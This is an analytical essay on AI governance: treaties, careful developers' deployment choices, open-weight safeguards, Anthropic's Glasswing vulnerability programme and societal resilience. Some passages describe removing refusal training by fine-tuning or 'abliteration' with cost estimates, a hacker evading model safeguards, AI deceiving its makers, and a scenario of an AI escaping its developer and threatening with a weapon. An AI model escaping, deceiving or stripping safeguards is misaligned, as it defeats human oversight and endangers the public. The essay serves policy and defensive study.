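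Politico's sources described the planned compact as a coalition of the willing, though few of them knew what it would contain, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The compact would still need support from the United States and China. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. King Charles III launched a separate set of principles with AI companies on 4 December, but these are also voluntary and aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

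Middle powers may have more influence over the supply of chips than over the countries that own most of the chips. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, are home to essential suppliers. If such countries let their companies sell only to buyers who accepted inspections, a treaty could be much easier to enforce. That would cost the companies a lot of money, and the Dutch already object to an American proposal for tighter controls on China.

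Britain can also offer expertise. Its AI Security Institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American equivalent. Other governments could use its evaluations without trusting a company or a rival superpower. The evaluations would help with testing declared models, but not with finding hidden ones.

### Is an agreement feasible?

The best reason for optimism is that only a few countries would have to agree at first. The United States and China host most of the world's AI compute. Together with the handful of countries that supply advanced chips, they could restrict almost every large training project. The United States and China also have reasons to cooperate even if they don't believe in the danger of a misaligned superintelligence. Both want to keep terrorists from getting better weapons, and to avoid a war triggered by an AI system attacking one country's hospitals.

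This concentration makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it doesn't give the two governments a reason to want one. A halt would take away the American lead, a loss that Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks. It would also leave China with far fewer chips than the United States for running existing models. Each government could reasonably think it was giving up more than the other. Letting China buy more chips for use in monitored facilities could narrow the gap, but the American government has been moving the other way.

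Distrust also affects the details. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the executive council must approve special inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. Unless the detailed rules made an exception, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, but a treaty that relied on those alone would be far less reassuring than one that let inspectors visit suspicious sites.

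The most serious objection is that a state could gain a great deal by cheating. Suppose it gains *G* if its secret project succeeds and loses *C* if others discover it. If the project stays hidden with probability *q*, the state benefits on average from cheating when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*. For a 24-month project in the earlier example, *G* would have to be more than 11 times *C*. For a six-month project, the state would benefit on average even if *C* were slightly larger than *G*. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance might accept that risk, particularly if the only penalty was sanctions.

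However, *G* may be negative. If leaders believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have no reason to build one in secret, and they would welcome inspections that showed their rivals weren't building one either. Much of the disagreement over feasibility is therefore about what leaders will come to believe. In 2024 the Chinese delegation treated loss of control as a theoretical problem. In 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and one American model led a reluctant administration to reopen talks. Opinions can evidently change fast, but worrying about cyberattacks and accidents is still far from believing that winning the race would be worthless.

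States outside the agreement would be a problem even if Washington and Beijing were both convinced. Most could not build a frontier system without imported chips, and sanctions could be severe if the two largest economies imposed them together. But members could not easily attack a nuclear-armed state that had stockpiled chips, just as nobody was willing to attack North Korea. If methods improved enough, a stockpile that was too small when the treaty began could become large enough. Members would then have to accept the danger, risk a war or restart their own research, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might restart the research.

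## What can the most careful developers do about the rest?

Suppose an AI company is about to finish a system that could transform the world economy, but isn't sure the system is safe. Deploying it too soon may cause a global catastrophe, but waiting too long may let a less careful company deploy one first. Holden Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. He compares the developers to people racing through a minefield in which one mine could kill them all.

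Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. The company thinks its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe now, and would have a 2% chance after another year of safety work. It puts the risk from its rival's system at 20%. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys within the year, and assume that whoever deploys first can stop the other from ever deploying. The risk from waiting is then:

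20% × *q* + 2% × (1 − *q*)

This is below 10% if *q* is less than about 44%. If the rival is more likely than that to go first, the company lowers the total risk by deploying a system it considers dangerous.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. Karnofsky warns that developers will be inclined to think their own systems safer than other people's. If the rival's system is no riskier than the company's own, waiting is better unless the rival is certain to deploy first. It also matters whether the first to deploy can stop the other. If it can't, the rival may deploy anyway, and the company's haste will only have added the risk from its own system.

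### Karnofsky's plan for a careful developer

Karnofsky lists six things that careful developers and governments can do. The last column of the table shows how each could affect less careful developers.

| Action | What it involves | Effect on less careful developers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making one's own systems safe, then using them to help with further safety research | They can copy the methods |
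| Threat assessment | Testing whether systems are dangerous and demonstrating the results | They may slow down if the evidence convinces them |
| Avoiding races | Making deals with rivals, or merging with them | They have less reason to hurry |
| Selective information sharing | Publishing safety methods while protecting weights and code | They learn how to be safe without learning how to build more powerful systems |
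| Global monitoring | Helping governments to find dangerous projects | Governments can stop them |
| Defensive deployment | Releasing powerful systems quickly once they are safe | Their systems find it harder to do damage |

Selective sharing is difficult because the same fact can serve several purposes. A demonstration that a system can deceive its makers is a warning, but it also shows how capable the system is and may encourage others to build one. Karnofsky would publish safety techniques widely, show some demonstrations only to people who are likely to respond with caution, and keep weights secret. He thinks companies should practise making these decisions now, since their first attempts will probably be clumsy.

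To work out the details, he imagines a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagines an International AI Agency, which could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty organisation. The agency tracks projects, spreads good practice and tries to shut down dangerous work. It has influence mainly because governments respect its advice.

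At first, Magma works on alignment and security and tries to make deals with its competitors. Once it is confident that some of its systems are safe, it uses them for research and protection. If less careful developers are still about to deploy something catastrophic, the agency can ask governments to stop them, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary. As a last resort, Karnofsky would consider letting Magma deploy a system that might be misaligned, because doing nothing might be more dangerous.

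Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency both have good intentions and trust each other. The real world has no such agency, and its leading companies are much less than two years ahead of their competitors. Without an agency, careful developers can try to make the others safer by giving them good methods, or they can use their lead to limit what the others can do.

### Who will pay the safety tax?

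A developer's decision to adopt a safety method depends partly on the safety tax. A self-interested actor has a reason to adopt the method when:

*c* < *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the safety tax in money, *d* is how much the actor thinks the method reduces the probability of a catastrophe, and *L* is the loss the actor itself would suffer in one. For the world as a whole, the method is worth adopting when *c* is less than *d* × *W*, where *W* is everyone's combined loss.

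Suppose a method costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves the world $1 billion on average. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, so the method saves the company's owners only $20 million on average. They will reject it, along with any equally effective method that costs between $20 million and $1 billion.

Governments can narrow this gap by making companies liable for the harm they cause, but this works only up to the amount a company can pay before it goes bankrupt. They can also require the method by law. Researchers can make the method cheaper, or produce evidence that raises the company's estimate of *d*. Such evidence may be especially valuable for reckless developers, since many of them take risks because they think *d* is close to zero. A developer who accepts that a catastrophe would kill its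 own staff and owners has a strong reason to pay for the method, though a weaker one than the world has.

In a race, delay may be the largest part of *c*. Karnofsky expects that some developers would probably not build safe systems even if they took only about 10% more effort to build than dangerous ones.

Some safety methods also make AI more useful, so developers adopt them without persuasion. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They were partly trying to solve the alignment problem, but the technique also made language models much better at following instructions, and almost every developer now uses some version of it. But customers pay for a system that behaves well in ordinary use, and Karnofsky worries that building one may take much less work than building a system that would still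 behave well if it had the chance to seize power.

The inequality assumes that the actor wants to avoid the harm. People who want help with an attack lose something they value when a model refuses, so they will remove the safeguard even if keeping it adds no expense. To protect against them, a developer has to build safeguards that others can't easily remove.

### Safeguards inside open weights

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. People who have the weights can undo this with a little extra training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which ten unrelated examples were enough to break a method meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats resistance to such tampering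 as an unsolved problem.

It may be better not to teach the model the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might be about dangerous biology. For some models, a second program then checked part of the flagged text and restored harmless documents. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

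The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of other abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (pieces of words) of biology text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even the more elaborate version of the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

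The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. The tests also measured knowledge of related but harmless facts, so a high score doesn't mean a model could help somebody make a weapon.

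Ten thousand steps is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable training text could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing. They then ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins.

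Removing the viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. But training the filtered models on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and don't know how well the results apply to other designs.

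Restoring what a filter removed costs more for larger models, so filtering might work better at the frontier. By a standard rule of thumb, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took less than 0.5% of the computation used to train it. If the same share applied to Kimi K2.5, restoring it would cost roughly $35,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a serious criminal group. This estimate is very rough, since nobody has run the test on a model of that size and language models may behave differently.

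One successful attacker may also be enough to defeat a model's safeguards for everyone. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for anyone to download. A filter therefore makes misuse harder for the first person who removes it, but may do nothing to stop people who download the altered model later.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove most texts about viruses without making a model worse at law or physics, but hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which customers want. For abilities like this, researchers are trying to confine the dangerous ability to one part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users. So far, they have done this only with small models.

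### Are other developers adopting these methods?

Filtering has spread widely. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and several specialised biology models among those whose developers have used it. But when O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from frontier developers in 2025, they found that no developer had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked that the filtering worked, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the filtering was.

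Zhipu announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. The model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. In the meantime, it gave the model to selected security partners to evaluate. It missed its own deadline for publishing the weights and released them on 28 August.

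This is a real change in behaviour, because Zhipu accepted a delay in a competitive market. But the delay was only two weeks, and the safeguards were not durable. Anthropic later altered a copy of the model using a technique called "abliteration", which weakens the internal patterns behind refusals. Kumari reports that the altered model had weaker refusals but could still do most of its normal tasks.

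In November 2026 Zhipu and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after further training, and should set stricter limits for open models than for closed ones.

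Many of these ideas come from researchers in Britain and the United States, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework is therefore good evidence that safety knowledge crosses borders, even between competitors, but weaker evidence that the knowledge will restrain anyone. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a fixed test for each part of the risk, which leaves a company a lot of room to decide that its own model is safe. They also don't cover loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That seems too relaxed, since every additional group able to modify a powerful system could lose control of it.

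American companies have a similar record. One critic complained in 2024 that AI companies faced pressure to publish some kind of safety policy but little pressure to publish a good one, and that Meta and xAI had none. Meta has since published one, but a company gives up much less by writing a policy than by delaying a product.

### Turning a lead into lasting safety

If some developers refuse to be careful, the careful ones may want to use their lead to stop them. The most ambitious version of this plan is Yudkowsky's pivotal act, which would prevent anyone else from building unaligned AI.

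The argument for a single decisive act is that dangerous AI gets harder to police as it gets cheaper to build. One supporter of concentrating AI in a few projects concludes that the authorities must either keep expanding their surveillance or take some early action that makes it unnecessary. A developer that needs *s* months to make its system safe and *a* months to carry out such an action must have a lead of more than *s* + *a* months.

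A pivotal act would require an AI strong enough to defeat every other country's defences and safe enough to trust with that task. A developer that could build such a system would already have solved much of the alignment problem. If the developer wrongly believed it had done so, the attempt might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Other states would also have good reason to sabotage any project they suspected of planning such an act, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

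Success would create a different danger, because an organisation able to stop everyone else from building AI could probably stop them from doing many other things. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it, if AI improved itself fast enough. The note also considers the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

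A leader can use its advantage less forcefully than by disabling rivals' computers. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers will release safe systems first, win most of the customers, and spend the income on the next generation. Less careful developers would then always have weaker systems and fewer resources. The careful developers have to stay ahead in every generation, because a single reckless company that overtook them could undo the plan.

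### Is the lead long enough?

Magma's lead of six months to two years is optimistic, because open-weight models usually follow closed ones by four to ten months. If a developer had a six-month lead and spent four months making its system safe, it would have two months left to act. That might be enough time to demonstrate the danger convincingly to governments, but it seems too little to negotiate a treaty or rebuild the world's critical software.

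Even a developer far ahead of the open-weight models may have no useful lead over its main competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both made the April 2026 jump in hacking ability. Without such a lead, a developer would need its competitor's cooperation to slow down without losing its position.

Amodei has argued that a temporary American lead over China could become permanent, because AI systems will help build better AI systems. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic gives this argument some support, but only if trailing developers can't use their own models in the same way. Critics reply that a country that openly seeks lasting dominance gives others a strong motive to ally against it, steal its technology or attack while they still can. In that case, the leading country would have to use some of its added advantage to protect its lead.

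### One project or several?

A lead might be easier to use if all the leading Western developers joined a single project, because they could combine their chips and would no longer need to race one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, though it describes the question as very uncertain.

A critic of the note argues that it overlooks the main advantage of a single project, which is that fewer developers would risk building a catastrophic system. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building one, the total risk is 5% with one project and 23% with five. More projects also make theft more likely. The critic supposes that thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 70%, even if the chance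 for each is only 33%.

One author replies that every extra project is also another attempt to solve alignment. He thinks the world would be safer with five projects, two of which had found a solution, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of finding it. For example, a responsible company could change how everyone else behaves by publishing proof that ordinary training produces deceptive AI. He believes this benefit outweighs the risk from extra projects for now, but that it may not once AI can design weapons that could end the world.

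Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on how readily the other projects would adopt a solution. If the three projects without a solution copied one before deploying anything dangerous, having five projects would clearly be better. If they refused to accept the safety tax, the world would still face three gambles. The critic thinks companies are unlikely to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and points out that these companies had published little safety research directly useful in products.

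Forethought's own argument is that a single project would concentrate power. With several projects, rival experts can expose wrongdoing, and companies have to sell good systems to the public to stay in business. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would probably work closely with the US government, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to obey one person. These conditions would make a coup easier. Rules could require the project to share its technology and accept outside checks, but the people in charge might ignore the rules once they had enough power.

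A merger might not give the West a longer lead either. China could respond by combining its own projects. A large government programme might be slowed by bureaucracy, and it would be a more tempting target for spies. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to slow down when caution mattered most.

Even a perfect merger would include only some of the developers. Suppose there are ten capable developers, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five of them are Western. Merging those five into one project with the same 5% risk would cut the total risk from 40% to 26%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the developers outside the merger, whom the new project would have to persuade, outcompete or stop. Governments could instead get a similar benefit by making every Western developer pass the same safety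 checks, without giving one organisation sole control of the technology.

### Advancing safety faster than capability

The leading developers have to choose which research to do first, whether or not they merge. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. It doesn't require anyone to prevent a technology permanently. If a dangerous capability arrives in month 24 and a way to make it safe arrives in month 30, the world is exposed for six months. Research that brings the safety method forward by four months and the capability forward by one would cut the exposure to three months.

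The usual objection is that nobody can separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Training on human judgements began partly as safety work and helped make chatbots a huge commercial success. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could reveal deception, but they could also show engineers how to make the model more capable. Even a test for dangerous abilities gives other developers a target. Nielsen criticises alignment research on similar grounds.

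The objection holds for a lot of research, but not all of it. Protecting weights from thieves, filtering out dangerous biology, and testing how easily an attacker can undo the filter do almost nothing to make a model more capable. The value of research that both reduces risk and makes models more capable depends on which effect is larger and who benefits.

There is a case for leading developers to publish a discovery that improves both safety and capability, provided that it is cheap enough for others to adopt and doesn't help people who want to do harm. Followers already have a strong commercial reason to find ways of making AI more capable, and they usually succeed within months, so publishing usually speeds them up by a few months at most. They have much less reason to develop an expensive safety method, so if the leaders keep one secret, the followers may never have it. The case is weaker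 for a developer whose plan depends on its lead, because that lead may be only a few months.

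## Can the world be defended once dangerous AI is in many hands?

Chip controls, treaties and careful developers can slow the spread of dangerous AI, but open-weight models have usually matched closed ones within months. Several writers therefore think it is easier to make the world harder to harm than to keep dangerous AI from spreading. They call this resilience or adaptation, and AI companies would do only part of the work. For example, hospitals would update their software, and companies that make DNA would screen their customers' orders.

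### The case for resilience

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems people build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls also block useful applications, not just harmful ones. They recommend adding societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while holding fixed the capability and how widely it has spread. Adaptation can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. If a criminal group has a model that is good at hacking, the police might deter it from attacking a hospital, up-to-date software might make the attack fail, and backups might let the hospital keep treating patients if the attack succeeds.

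In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the most advanced models from policies that target a fixed level of capability. Preventing misuse requires the second kind, because terrorists need only a model good enough to help them. Such a model keeps getting cheaper to build. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

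Toner would prepare during the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier models. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer gets longer if a capability spreads later, so she supports keeping new frontier models private for a while. It also gets longer if researchers can forecast the capability before it appears.

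If a defence takes *D* months to install, researchers give *F* months' warning before a dangerous capability first appears, and the capability spreads *B* months after it appears, the world is exposed for *D* − *F* − *B* months. With 24 months to install, six months' warning and a six-month lag, the exposure is 12 months. Holding the capability back for another three months would cut the exposure to nine months, while installing the defence in half the time would remove it.

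Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They warn that one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat nonproliferation. Their historical example of resilience is software that automatically searches for security flaws. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download the tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

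Resilience may be politically hard to achieve. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and businesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government is good at organising these. They concede that restrictions on AI companies are tempting because a president can impose them alone. Governments may therefore neglect resilience, even though it would protect people better, because it requires more people to cooperate.

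Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin emphasises protection that doesn't require anyone to control everybody else. For example, air filters in public buildings would protect people from a new virus no matter who made it.

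### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested the idea of a buffer in practice in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its general skill with software. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. Besides the launch partners, more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June the programme had roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)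 announced about 150 more.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found about 23,000 possible flaws. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that by 22 May reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of these as serious. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 530 of the confirmed flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they had too few people to write fixes.

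The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details behind its figures. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* gave a partly innocent explanation: it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and some fixes never get a public notice.

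That explanation is weaker now. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. The share with a known fix had fallen from 14% in May to 12%. The comparison isn't exact, because the May figures cover only serious flaws and the November figures may include milder ones. But the backlog has clearly grown. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 28 flaws a day and learned of three or four fixes a day. At that rate of fixes, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix the remaining flaws.

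### The buffer compared with the time repairs take

The table compares the length of the buffer with the time it takes to fix software. The usual disclosure periods come from Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, the average time to write a fix from eWeek, and the last two figures from Aspen Digital.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From a closed model to an open-weight model of similar ability | Usually 4 to 10 months |
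| From the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights | Almost 5 months |
| Writing a fix for a serious flaw | About 2 weeks on average |
| Customary secrecy if there is no fix | 90 days from discovery |
| Customary secrecy once there is a fix | About 45 days |
| Fully resolving a flaw that attackers already exploit | 43 days (median) |
| From a flaw's publication to the first attack that uses it | Under 1 day on average |

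The buffer is easily long enough to repair a single flaw. If maintainers write the fix in two weeks and an organisation takes the median 43 days to deal with the flaw, the whole process takes about two months. The difficulty is that there are many flaws and many slow organisations. Half of the cases behind that median took longer than 43 days, even though these were flaws that organisations had the most urgent reason to fix. The median had also risen from 32 days.

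Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because it draws attackers' attention to the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. A programme that finds thousands of flaws without helping people install the fixes may leave the slowest users more exposed than before. These users are likely to include schools, hospitals and small government offices.

More money for repairs might therefore have achieved more than a better model for finding flaws. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as in donations to open-source security groups, though partners could also use the credits to write fixes. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for coordinating reports of flaws. Aspen Digital welcomed it but found no public explanation of how Gold Eagle would check fixes or help organisations that couldn't afford to install them.

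The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack because recent open models lag less far behind the frontier.

### Did open weights make the restriction pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) argued that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from criminals. He was writing on 26 June, two weeks after the US government restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models. He expected everyone to be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on a desktop computer. He therefore thought governments should spend less effort on restrictions and more on improving security.

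Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two commercial models from late 2025. The hacker wasn't very skilled, and he left his CV on a computer used for the attacks. Investigators found that the models' safeguards had flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks the hacker could now use an open model that runs on his own machine. Uren also doubts that stronger safeguards would have helped much, because legitimate security testing and crime can look the same to someone who doesn't know the user's intentions.

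This is good evidence that restricting the best model won't stop ordinary hacking, but weaker evidence that restricting Mythos Preview was pointless, because that restriction was aimed at attacks ordinary models couldn't carry out. Uren acknowledged that an open model from January had been worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi K3, which came out the month after his article, still fell well short of the leading American models on the hardest tasks.

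GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser test in August. By that measure, the restriction gave defenders almost five months. Uren called the debate moot about two months before that period ended, so he was early, but he was right about the direction.

Like open weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 limited what the restriction could achieve, because it had made a similar jump in hacking ability in the same month. The security researcher Niels Provos also reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries with older commercial models by connecting them to software that managed their tools and memory. His result shows that finding flaws depends on this software as well as the model. However, finding a known flaw again may be easier than finding it for the first time.

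It's harder to say how much good the five months did. The partners' repairs may have prevented some attacks, but nobody can count how many. Anthropic's partners found 10,000 serious flaws, and the company hasn't published data showing how many they had fixed by August. The case supports a temporary restriction only if defenders repair a large share of the flaws they find.

### Cyber, biological and physical threats

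Software is in some ways the easiest thing to defend, because a company can send the same fix to millions of computers. The installation times and the last column in this table are rough judgements.

| Threat | What a defence needs | Time to install worldwide | Who gains from better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding and fixing flaws, monitoring, backups | Weeks for a simple fix, years for old equipment | Attackers at first; perhaps defenders later, as they can test software before releasing it |
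| Biological | Screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks, protective equipment, vaccines, cleaner air | Months for some screening, a year or more for a new vaccine, many years for buildings | Probably attackers, while trials and manufacturing remain slow |
| Physical | Guards, barriers, defences against drones, spare parts | Usually years | Depends on the target and on who can manufacture more |

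*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, makes similar estimates of the offence-defence balance (how hard it is to attack compared with protecting), which it describes as speculative. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, cyber as moderately favouring them, and physical defence as dependent on the situation.

Biology is the most worrying case because protection against a pathogen can't be downloaded like a software fix. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they still arrived almost a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI could greatly speed up vaccine design without doing much to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing or refrigerated transport.

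Attackers also face slow physical steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering some open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at solving laboratory problems. But anyone who wants to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to make these steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

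Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. She argued in 2025 that the buffer, the time before a new AI capability becomes widely available, had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If open models lag behind the leading models in biology by the usual amount of time, that buffer may be over, but several of her measures would take years.

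Physical attacks limit attackers and defenders more evenly. An AI system can copy itself but can't copy a drone, so an attacker has to buy or build every weapon. Defenders also have to install equipment at each place they want to protect, and an attacker can look for one they have missed. Better AI would favor whichever side could turn designs into working machines faster.

More money may not help much in some of these fields. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers defence less neglected than other work on AI risk, because cybersecurity and public health already have their own experts and budgets. That is true of the fields as a whole, but some problems within them are neglected. For example, the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down had too few people to fix important flaws.

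### Why good AGIs might fail to protect the world

The hope that good AI will stop bad AI becomes more important as systems improve. In a summary of Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that well-behaved AGIs would fail in many scenarios. Together with a later revision of his introduction to the subject, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, it gives six main reasons:

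1. There may be no good AGIs when they are needed. If nobody has solved alignment, the first systems could all be out of control.
2. Attack may be easier than defence. An out-of-control AGI could cause a pandemic, a war or a blackout, and its opponents would have to prevent all of them.
3. People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. A government might refuse to let even a well-tested system control its power grid, for example.
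4. Good AGIs may lack resources. An out-of-control AGI can steal money and computing power, or get them by lying.
5. Good AGIs have to work for many people who disagree. An out-of-control AGI doesn't need its opponents' permission or a majority vote.
6. Defenders may need to stop dangerous AGIs from being built at all, which is much more aggressive than guarding a network.

The first reason is the most serious, because better cooperation among defenders won't help if none of their systems is trustworthy. It also affects many developers at once if they all use the same flawed alignment method.

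The reasons based on trust and disagreement depend more on circumstances. People already let software block suspicious payments without asking anyone first, and they might give defensive AI more authority after a serious attack. Defenders also have some advantages in resources. Law-abiding defenders can spend money openly, work with the police and use most of the world's computing power, while an out-of-control system would at first have to hide.

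Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The other options he considers are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI (a kind of pivotal act), relying on friendly AGIs that nobody can correct or switch off, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a disaster. He thinks none of these three is likely to happen. Even so, he strongly supports protecting humanity against pandemics and nuclear war, because he sees no conflict between this and preventing out-of-control AGI.

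### Legal limits and the single decisive domain

A defensive AI that belongs to a law-abiding organisation has to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares several legal forms it could take. A private security company may have little power outside its clients' servers. A police force can act only within its own country and only after someone breaks the law, so a police AI would have no legal grounds to stop a system that gained power by persuading people without committing a crime. Armies and security services can act abroad, but doing so might start a war.

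Governments can change laws, and they already restrict some dangerous activities before anyone gets hurt. But giving defensive AI broad powers to enter computers or stop projects would itself be dangerous. Whoever controlled it could use it against political opponents, and a misaligned defensive AI would already have the access it needed to do great harm.

The post also states a "single domain theorem", under which attackers defeat the entire defence if they can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This challenges what engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers together provide good protection because their holes are in different places.

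The theorem is true mostly because of how the post words it. If winning in one domain is enough to take over the world, then someone who wins there can take over the world. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a domain exists, which is the important question. A defender can be weak in one domain without losing everything. A terrible pandemic, for example, wouldn't by itself give its creator control of the survivors.

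The post's example also involves more than one domain. An AI system escapes from its developer, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Computer security, human judgement and the weapon's safeguards could each interrupt this plan. Even after the attack, people would have to decide whether to obey the system.

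Suppose, using made-up figures, that there are three independent routes to takeover, each requiring four steps, and that defenders have a 50% chance of stopping each step. Any given route would succeed about 6% of the time, and the chance of at least one succeeding would be 18%. If one route had only a single step, that chance would rise to 56%. Adding a second, equally good barrier to the short route would lower it to 34%.

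So defenders should find the shortest route and add barriers there first. The single-domain claim is right that a strong defence elsewhere can't make up for a route with no barriers. But barriers on the same route multiply one another's effect, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. A system clever enough to get past one might get past the others in the same way.

### When the attacker is stronger than its defenders

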